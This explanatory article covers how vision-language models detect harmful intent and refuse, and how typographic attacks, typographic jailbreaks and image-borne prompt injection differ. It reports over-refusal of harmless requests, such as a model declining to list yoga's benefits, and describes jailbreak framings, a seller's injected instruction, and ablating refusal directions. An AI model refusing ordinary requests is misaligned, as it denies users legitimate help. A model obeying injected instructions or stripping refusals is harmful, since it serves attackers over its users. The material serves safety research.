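# How vision-language models recognise harmful intent in jailbreak prompts, and how typographic attacks differ

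## What are jailbreak prompts and typographic attacks?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all accept images. People use these models to ask about photographs, read documents and charts, and operate web browsers from screenshots. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak prompt is an input that someone writes to get the harmful help anyway. A typographic attack uses written words inside an image. Some typographic attacks carry a harmful request, while others only make the model misdescribe a picture.

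In this field, harmful intent means the unsafe goal that a request serves, judged from the request and not from the user's mind. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same sentence, and the model has only that sentence to judge by. Intent recognition means evidence, inside the model or in its answer, that it classifies a request as harmful. Refusal means an answer that declines to give the harmful help. A model might do one without the other, so the terms are not interchangeable.

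### The parts of a vision-language model

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, describe the usual arrangement. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. The connector, typically a small neural network, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence,

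(v₁, v₂, …, t₁, t₂, …),

where each v is an image token, which came from the picture, and each t is a text token, a word or piece of a word from the typed prompt. From this sequence it generates the answer, one token at a time.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open research model, cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Its encoder represents each patch as 1,024 numbers, and its connector turns those into 4,096 numbers. Other models compress the image into fewer tokens. Google's Gemma 3 starts from 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges every 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token and also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL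 Technical Report* (2025). The language model then handles the image tokens much as it handles words. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the patch vectors go into the context like the embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

Gemma 4 and a model called Fuyu are exceptions, because they have no separate image encoder and map patches almost directly into the language model's input (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*). The designs of many commercial models are secret. A survey by Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, lists the encoder, connector and language model of seven open systems, but only the language model for GPT-4V and Gemini. Outside researchers can look inside open models but mostly have only the answers from closed ones.

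### How writing in a picture reaches the language model

In the standard design, the language model has to extract any writing in an image from the image tokens, without a separate program to transcribe it. A street sign arrives as tokens in the same form as the tree next to it. Developers deliberately train models to read text this way. The Qwen Team collected 30 million samples for text recognition in real-world images and synthesised about 30 million more in many languages.

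Researchers can partly observe how a vision-language model reads text in an image. Li, Zhao and colleagues took the image tokens at layer 25 of LLaVA's 32-layer language model and looked up the vocabulary word that each token most resembled. For a photograph of a bear on a log, the tokens matched words such as "bear", "fur" and "rock", roughly where those things appeared. For a screenshot of a short program that prints a greeting, tokens in the area of the greeting matched "hello" and "world".

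Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found attention heads that transcribe text in images, a task known as optical character recognition (OCR). Attention heads are components that copy information from one position in the sequence to another. When Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed an image containing the word "bike", these heads drew on the tokens that covered the word. When the researchers forced the same heads to draw on a bird's wing instead, the model output "feathers". Disabling the top-ranked 10% of heads destroyed the model's ability to transcribe. The mechanisms for reading words and naming objects therefore seem to overlap, which may be relevant when a picture contains both an object and a word that contradicts it.

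To find where in the language model this happens, Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared photographs containing text with copies in which they had painted the text out. Subtracting the model's internal numbers for the second image from those for the first left the part that depended on the writing. Qwen3-VL-4B relied on that part most about halfway through its layers, where removing it cut reading accuracy by 69.6 percentage points. In two other model families, Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, the layers sensitive to its removal came earlier, between 6% and 25% of the way through. Feucht and colleagues, however, could decode words from image tokens at the first layer. The results are compatible if the information is present from the start and the model only uses it later.

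### Why refusal training is mostly about text

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes refusal as the product of post-training, the stage when developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it on unsafe inputs. Developers do this routinely with typed requests, but unsafe combinations of image and text are much harder to collect. Vision-language models therefore typically inherit their refusals from the language model inside them and get little safety training of their own.

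The inheritance is easiest to see in models that developers build by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these adapted models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, and six of the ten models in their study are of this kind. The other four are natively multimodal, meaning that images were part of the design from early on. One might expect their refusals to depend less on typed text, but only experiments can show whether they do.

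Text-heavy training may also make image-based attacks less effective. Models follow instructions in images less well than typed ones, and *See the Text* (2025) attributes this to how rarely such images appear in pretraining. A harmful request in an image might therefore get past refusal training but still receive a poor answer.

### Four attacks and one confusing name

An ordinary typed jailbreak prompt keeps the harmful request but changes the wording around it. The user might give the model a role to play, set the request inside a story, or claim that the developer has lifted the rules. For example, the user might ask for a scene in which a character explains something the model would refuse to explain if asked directly.

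Written words in an image can serve three other purposes. A classic typographic attack adds misleading words to a picture so that the model misidentifies what it shows. The famous example is an apple with a paper label reading "iPod". A typographic jailbreak, such as the FigStep attack, presents a harmful request as an image of text instead of typing it, but the request itself stays the same. In typographic prompt injection, a third party puts an instruction in an image that a model will read while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask a shopping assistant to compare two kettles, and one seller might have added small print to the product photo telling any AI to recommend theirs.

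| Attack | Who wrote the words | What the user wants | Does a harmful request exist? | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | The user, in typed text | Harmful help | Yes | The model gives the help |
| Classic typographic attack | Someone who altered the object or the image | A correct answer about the picture | No | The model answers from the words and gets the picture wrong |
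| Typographic jailbreak | The user, in an image | Harmful help | Yes | The model gives the help |
| Typographic prompt injection | A third party, in an image the model comes across | An ordinary task | Sometimes, depending on the instruction | The model follows the third party and not the user |

Research papers apply the term "typographic attack" to all three uses of text in images. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, use it for misclassification, jailbreaks and the hijacking of a model's task. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, define it as misleading text that draws answers away from the visual evidence, which is the classic attack, but their review of earlier work also lists FigStep and task hijacking under that heading. "Prompt injection" is also used inconsistently. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, use "typographic prompt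 injection" for harmful requests drawn as images, which are typographic jailbreaks in the table's terms, while *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats visual prompt injection and typographic attacks as the same thing. The survey by Dai and colleagues is clearer because it sorts attacks by goal, with jailbreak attacks aiming at harmful output and "camouflage" attacks at false output.

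The distinction matters because recognising harmful intent can only help when a request has harmful intent. Someone who photographs an apple labelled "iPod" and asks what fruit it is has made an innocent request. A model that recognised every harmful request could still answer "iPod", and refusing would be no improvement. The defence that Lu and colleagues built against classic typographic attacks treats a refusal as an invalid answer, whereas in a jailbreak test a refusal is the desired result.

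Prompt injections can fall on either side of this line. An instruction in an image to send the user's private files to a stranger is harmful, and refusal training might lead the assistant to reject it. Refusal training doesn't normally cover instructions like the one in the kettle seller's small print. The assistant should ignore that instruction because the user did not write it, which means the assistant must judge who is entitled to give instructions.

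### Hidden states, directions and probes

Researchers examine a model's internal numbers to find out whether it has recognised that a request is harmful. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers at every token position. The list at one layer and position is called a hidden state, and it represents the input so far. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each hidden state has 4,096 entries. Li, Zhang and colleagues read the hidden states at the last position of the input, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to begin its answer.

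Hidden states are easier to think about as points in space. If harmful requests tend to land in one region and harmless requests in another, a direction leads from the harmless region to the harmful one. The simplest way to find it is to subtract the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the harmful requests, a method called the difference of means.

In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers. The hidden states for two harmful requests average (5, 6), and those for two harmless requests average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a hidden state on r measures how far the state lies along that direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, so the projection of (4, 6) is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2.

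| Request | Hidden state | Projection on r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Harmful B | (6, 6) | 8.4 |
| Harmless A | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Harmless B | (3, 2) | 3.4 |

The group averages project to 7.8 and 2.8, so their midpoint is 5.3. A new request with hidden state (4, 5) projects to 6.4, which is on the harmful side.

A linear probe can also separate the groups, but it is trained to do so. It computes w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the sign of the result matches the labels. The probe may find a different direction from the difference of means. In the example, the second entry alone separates the groups, so w = (0, 1) with b = −4 would also work. When the hidden state has thousands of entries, far more directions can separate the groups by chance.

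What a probe learns also depends on how the researcher sorts the examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that a probe trained on harmful against safe content may only learn to detect subject matter such as weapons. They sorted by behaviour instead, comparing harmful requests that the model had refused with safe requests that it had answered. This is one reason to distinguish a harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, from a refusal direction, whose strength drives the model to refuse.

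An accurate probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. Steinberg and Gal remove a direction r from a hidden state h by subtracting h's projection onto r, which leaves h − (h · r)r. They do this for several directions at once. In the example, (4, 5) becomes (0.16, −0.12), whose projection onto r is zero. Researchers can also add a multiple of r to push the state the other way. If the model's answers change as predicted, the direction plays some part in producing them.

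### Counting refusals and successful attacks

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as getting harmful help from the model. Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses. A high refusal rate is good on harmful prompts but indicates over-refusal on harmless ones. A model that refused every prompt would be useless, even though its attack success rate would be zero.

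The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a muddled or irrelevant answer. With text in images, this happens because the model cannot read the words. When Balakrishnan and colleagues drew requests in very small lettering, attack success against GPT-4o fell to 0.3%. Poor legibility is a more likely explanation than excellent safety training, since success against all four models they tested rose once the lettering was large enough to read.

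Keyword counting is a quick way to identify refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It misses refusals worded differently, and it can wrongly count an answer as a refusal when it opens with an apology and then helps. Suppose that out of 100 harmful prompts, a model refuses 70 with a stock phrase and 15 in other words, gives harmful help on 10, and answers 5 with something irrelevant. Keyword counting gives a refusal rate of 70%, when the true rate is 85%. If the researcher counts all the other answers as successful attacks, the attack success rate comes out at 30% instead of 10%.

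For this reason, many researchers now have another language model judge each answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues use a list of 17 refusal phrases only as a first pass or quick indicator, and rely on GPT-4o for their main refusal rates. They also measure the total probability that the model being tested gives, for the first token of its reply, to the openings of those 17 phrases. This measure is fast and needs no finished answer, so it suits experiments that change one internal component at a time, but like the phrase list, it can miss unusual refusals.

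A judge model makes mistakes too, and its results depend on the question it is given. "Did the model refuse?" and "Did the model comply with the harmful request?" will classify a vague or irrelevant answer differently, so rates from two papers are hard to compare unless the judging was similar. The judge can also be one of the models it scores, as when Balakrishnan and colleagues used GPT-4o to score all four of their target models, including GPT-4o itself.

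## How does a model recognise harm and turn it into a refusal?

Most of what researchers know about refusal comes from text-only language models, and vision-language models usually inherit their refusal behaviour from models of this kind. In text-only models, recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it seem to be partly separate steps. The evidence for this comes mainly from small models, and later work suggests a more complicated relationship.

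### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point. It studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that each had a single direction in its hidden states that controlled refusal.

Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the message and the start of the model's answer. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every closing token. Each difference was a candidate direction. They tested each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing little else.

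Removing the direction at every layer and token made the models give unsafe answers to harmful instructions they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse ordinary requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous.

That reply has two possible explanations. The added direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous and therefore refuse, or it may have made the model refuse and then produce a reason for refusing. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, but say that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method cannot distinguish the two explanations, because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. Subtracting one average from the other therefore mixes harmfulness with refusal.

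### Two token positions

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Many of the harmless requests contain alarming words. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a way of trading on the stock market.

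The researchers compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole template, just before the answer begins. The model has processed the entire request by both points, so only the template's closing tokens separate them.

Those few tokens turned out to affect refusal. Zhao and colleagues gave the models harmful instructions with and without them:

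| Model | Refusal rate with closing tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The drop suggests that the models form part of their refusal while processing the closing tokens. This is weak evidence by itself, since an unfamiliar format could affect a model's behaviour in other ways, and all three models still refused most requests. But it gave the researchers a reason to ask what the hidden state represents before the model processes those tokens.

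### Where the misjudged requests fall

Zhao and colleagues first averaged the hidden states of requests that the model had handled correctly. At each layer and position, this gave one centre for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones. They then measured which centre a new request was closer to, using

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless),

where h is the new request's hidden state and each μ is a centre. The cosine similarity, cos, measures how nearly two lists of numbers point the same way. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A positive s puts the request with the refused harmful group, and a negative s puts it with the accepted harmless group.

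Both centres come from correctly handled requests, in which the model refused the harmful ones and accepted the harmless ones, so the centres alone can't separate harm from refusal. Misjudged requests can be used to test which of the two matters more at each position. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted fell, on average, on the harmful side, and harmless requests that it had refused fell on the harmless side. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the misjudged requests grouped by whether the model had refused them. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens and found that both kinds of misjudged request grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

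Averaging s over all layers gives each request two numbers: a harm score at the end of the instruction and a refusal score at the end of the template. Here is how four requests might look, with invented figures:

| Request | Harm score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful, refused | 0.70 − 0.45 = +0.25 | 0.72 − 0.40 = +0.32 |
| B: harmful, accepted | 0.60 − 0.48 = +0.12 | 0.45 − 0.59 = −0.14 |
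| C: harmless, refused | 0.41 − 0.63 = −0.22 | 0.61 − 0.50 = +0.11 |
| D: harmless, accepted | 0.38 − 0.68 = −0.30 | 0.35 − 0.71 = −0.36 |

The signs agree for A and D, which the model handled correctly, but not for B and C. With B, the model's hidden state resembled those of other harmful requests, but the model answered anyway. C might be a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room, which the model classed as harmless but still refused.

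When Zhao and colleagues plotted scores for Llama 2, the harm score stayed positive for many of the harmful requests the model accepted, but not all. In some cases, the model may have failed to recognise the harm.

A refusal rate would record B as a failure without indicating which step had failed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two possible failures call for opposite remedies. If the harm signal is intact, developers need to repair the step that uses it, but if the signal is degraded, they need more or better safety data.

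The zero threshold is also a choice, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the groups probably overlap and the best cut-off may lie elsewhere. If it were 0.15, request B would count as one whose harm the model had failed to recognise. The opposite patterns at the two positions are therefore stronger evidence than the label on any single borderline request.

### The reply-inversion test

This is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by adding each to the hidden states of harmless requests. They took the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from the end of the template. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

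Since both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals cannot distinguish them. The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and declining would lead to different words, so they added a question after each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A request that looks more harmful should push the model towards refusing in ordinary chat, but towards "Certainly" in this task. A general tendency to decline should push it towards "No".

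| Original request | Change to the hidden states | Usual effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Moves towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Moves towards "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

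The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in both cases, while the refusal direction mostly did not. However, subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request tended to make the model answer "Certainly", even though this should not have made the request look more harmful. This fits the idea that the refusal direction affects whether the model says yes or no more than it affects the model's judgement of harm.

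This is the best evidence in the paper that the two directions differ, but some of the contrast could come from where the researchers added them. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing ones, because it had almost no effect when added to the earlier tokens alone. That weak effect is consistent with refusal forming late. The researchers also had to reword the question for different models, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

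A later replication, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), had mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies on the larger Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% on Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same strength, it flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal result therefore has support from more than one Qwen model but is doubtful for the Llama family.

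### Latent Guard

If a model can detect harm in a request and still answer it, a developer could use the harm score directly to block the request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector based on this score, called Latent Guard. It computes the two centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and flags any request with a harm score above zero. The model already computes the hidden states that the check needs, so the check adds very little computation and finishes before the answer begins.

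The tests compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. They used requests that each chat model had got wrong, including three kinds of successful jailbreak: meaningless strings added to the request, persuasive rewording and ready-made framings. Each cell shows Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's, in per cent.

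| Chat model | Added strings | Persuasion | Ready-made framings | Accepted harmful | Refused harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 41.6 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 76.0 | 93.9 / 45.5 | 100.0 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 / 99.2 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 78.5 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 / 97.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 54.6 / 59.4 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its clearest advantage was on persuasion prompts, although it missed 25% to 58% of them. These results fit the finding that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal more than the harm signal.

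However, Latent Guard had an advantage because its centres came partly from the same public collections as the test requests. It did much worse on unfamiliar material. In ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of unsafe inputs, while Latent Guard caught 34.0% using Qwen2 and 31.7% using Llama 3. Using Llama 2, Latent Guard caught 72.7% but correctly passed only 35.3% of safe inputs. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from that dataset to the harmful centre raised the range to 83% to 95%.

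Zhao and colleagues say the comparison may be unfair to Latent Guard because Meta trained Llama Guard on far more data. That is reasonable, but a developer choosing a filter would care more about how it performs on unfamiliar requests. The poor transfer also suggests that the harm score partly reflects the kinds of harm in the examples used to compute it.

Another of their experiments supports this. They computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category of risk, such as hate or political campaigning. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. In the reply-inversion test, subtracting this direction made the model answer "No" to every harmful request in that category. Subtracting the political campaigning direction instead did so for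 only 32% of them. The single harmfulness direction is therefore an average over several related directions, while refusal directions look more similar across categories.

The harm score held up well in one demanding test. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model then began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores for those requests hardly changed. The fine-tuning had mostly changed how the model used the harm signal.

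### More than one refusal direction

Later research has found that many directions can control refusal, not just one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for these directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found entire regions of them. Each region was a cone, so mixing its basic directions in any positive proportions gave another direction that worked. The cones had up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly, especially in small models.

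Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, some involving safety and others involving requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding almost any of them had much the same effect. On Gemma 2 9B, all 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of requests, including harmless ones. The style of refusal depended on which direction was added, and ranged from a safety warning to a confused request for more information. The researchers attribute this to a core of features that all the kinds share, plus others specific to each.

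These findings correct Arditi and colleagues on the number of directions, but a model could still represent harmfulness and refusal separately, using several directions for each. They do weaken one argument for this separation. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, and took this as a sign that the two work differently. But Wollschläger and colleagues showed that even directions at right angles can interact, since removing one from the hidden states also weakened the other in later layers.

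A low cosine can also come from the choice of examples. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found a similar value but withdrew the claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, because refusals of alarming but harmless prompts had lowered the cosine. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, vary even more. The cosine was 0.16 between harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal later on, but 0.977 when both directions came from overlapping examples at the same token. The reply-inversion test is much more informative than any of these cosines.

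### From the harm signal to the refusal

How a model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal is less clear, and seems to vary between model families. To see how much a model's general moral knowledge affects refusal, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of a hidden state from one request into a closely matched request with the opposite moral verdict. In OLMo-3-7B, copying 16 directions associated with moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harmfulness direction reproduced about as much of the effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal.

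OLMo's refusals therefore appear to depend on a narrow harm signal, and Llama's on something broader. The OLMo result is tentative because it comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the uncertainty range for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests on a graded scale, so it may be a poor guide to models with stronger safety training.

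Reblitz-Richardson used versions of OLMo released from throughout its training to trace when each direction appeared. The directions for moral content had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining. The refusal direction was mostly new after pretraining, since its cosine similarity with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was only 0.155. This fits the idea that a model learns what is harmful from ordinary text, and that safety training then links part of that knowledge to refusal.

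In reasoning models, the reasoning may also affect whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied the opening of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, an argument that a harmless request was harmful led to refusal in all seven cases. An argument that a refused request was harmless turned six of ten refusals into compliance. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that refusal is not always determined before the reasoning starts.

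It is also unclear whether these findings hold for larger models. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal comes mainly from models with 7 to 20 billion. Only the companies that build closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, can run these experiments on them. There is some evidence of the same separation when images are involved. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found directions in vision-language models that detected harm almost perfectly but did not control refusal.

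### What "the model believes" means

Zhao and colleagues call the harm score the model's internal "belief" that a request is harmful, meaning that the hidden state is closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. In the reply-inversion test, moving the hidden state along this direction also changes the model's replies about harm, at least in some models. We can therefore say that the model recognises harmful intent, in the limited sense that it classes the request as harmful.

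These results do not show that the model has weighed the request and reached a conclusion, or that it is aware of anything. When a model accepts a request despite a positive harm score, the harm signal may have been too weak to trigger a refusal, so the score does not show that the model knew better and chose to help. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why adding the harmfulness direction does not always make a model refuse.

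## Does refusal respond to pictures as it does to text?

Vision-language models usually refuse a harmful request when the user types it. They refuse less often when a picture supplies the harmful part, unless the picture contains readable writing. The most detailed evidence comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues, who tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and then searched them for the neurons responsible for refusal.

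### Pictures of harm and written requests

The ViSafe-Eval benchmark starts from 472 harmful intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. It combines three kinds of typed question with eight image conditions. The question states the harmful request outright, asks neutrally about the activity in the image, or asks about something harmless and unrelated. The image conditions are no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a picture related to the harmful intent, and the harmful request itself in plain, handwritten or poster lettering. This makes 24 combinations per intent, or about 11,300 answers per model.

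The table gives refusal rates in per cent for three of the combinations.

| Model | Typed harmful request, no image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful request written in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
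| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Every model refused the written request 6 to 51 percentage points more often than the picture. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read from the image.

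However, some of the gap may come from pictures that leave the harm unclear. In a written request, the user states exactly what they want, while a picture of someone at a laptop could illustrate fraud or ordinary office work. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that abstract harms such as fraud and privacy violations are hard to infer from an image alone.

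Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the typed request, even when the image stays the same. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* used a fixed set of harmful images and changed only the typed request, from harmful to neutral. The refusal rate fell from 89.4% to 17.2% on Molmo2 and from 94.7% to 62.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B.

When the typed request in ViSafe-Eval was openly harmful, the image made little difference to most models. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of these requests in all eight image conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, however, fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful picture. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image attached, even a blank one.

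Models refused 3.5% to 41.6% of harmless questions shown with an unrelated harmful picture. In some models, these refusals had little to do with harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of harmless questions with a harmful picture, 18.4% with a harmless photograph, 4.9% with a blank image and 3.5% with no image. This model therefore seems to refuse more often when a question comes with an unrelated picture, whether or not the picture is harmful.

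### The search for safety neurons

A neuron, in this study, is a single number that one component of a layer computes. Each model has roughly a million of them, and Li and colleagues looked for those that cause refusal in three steps:

1. They used linear probes, trained on refused harmful requests and answered safe ones, to narrow these down to about 2,000 candidates per model.
2. They took up to 500 of the strongest candidates and replaced each one's value with its average on safe requests, as though the input had looked safe. They did this for 250 harmful requests. If the model became less likely to open with a refusal phrase, and the drop was clearly larger than for 300 control neurons, they counted the candidate as a safety neuron.
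3. They held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and searched again, for three rounds in total. A model can compensate for the loss of some neurons with others, so a single search misses the backups. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

The researchers ran this search once with typed requests and once with pictures. The picture search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images, all paired with the same neutral question, so that only the image could reveal harm. It also covered an extra type of component, which gave it a better chance of finding something.

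The search found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model when it used typed requests, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. When it used pictures, it found between 0 and 9, with none in two models. One of these, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures used in the search, so there was little refusal to explain. The result for the other, Gemma-4-31B, is more informative because that model refused more than 90% of the pictures, yet no neuron passed the test.

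Disabling the text neurons reduced refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average across all the image conditions, while disabling the visual neurons changed it by about 1 point. When the harm was only in the picture, disabling the text neurons still reduced refusal by 20 points on average, but disabling the visual neurons raised it in six models and lowered it in two. The few visual neurons affected refusal of pictures similar to those used to find them, but the effect mostly disappeared on new pictures. These neurons may have responded to peculiarities of the image collection, since 82.5% of the harmful images came from one dataset.

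Disabling a neuron might remove a stock refusal phrase without changing the decision to refuse. To check for this, the researchers took the fall in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, and divided it by the fall in stock refusal phrases. A ratio near 1 means that the model began to comply, and a ratio near 0 means that it mostly refused in different words. On typed requests from ViSafe-Eval, the ratio was 0.97 for Gemma-4-31B but only 0.09 for Qwen3.5-9B. In most of the models, the text neurons affect the decision itself, but in a few they mainly affect the wording.

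### Five directions against fifty

Li and colleagues also compared text and pictures using directions in the hidden states. They found the directions that best separated harmful from safe inputs, removed a growing number of them at one layer, and counted how many stock refusals disappeared. To see how much damage any such change would do, they also removed random directions. These are the falls in refusal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points:

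| Directions removed | Typed requests | Typed requests, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

The effect on typed requests levelled off after about five directions, while the effect on pictures kept growing up to 50. Across the four models where the researchers could measure both, going from 5 to 50 directions added 1 to 5 points for text and 9 to 35 points for pictures. They conclude that a model's response to harmful text is concentrated in a few directions, while its response to harmful pictures is spread across many.

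This result is weaker than the one about neurons. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the picture effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B grew only from 22 to 28 points. The text effect was so small that it might have levelled off because the directions missed most of what drives refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction at every layer, which may be why a single direction had a much larger effect in their experiments. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking gives better evidence that refusal of typed requests depends on a few directions, because removing five cut it by 48 points and removing 50 cut it by 52. However, the model refused too few pictures for a comparison.

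### Refusal directions from text also work on images

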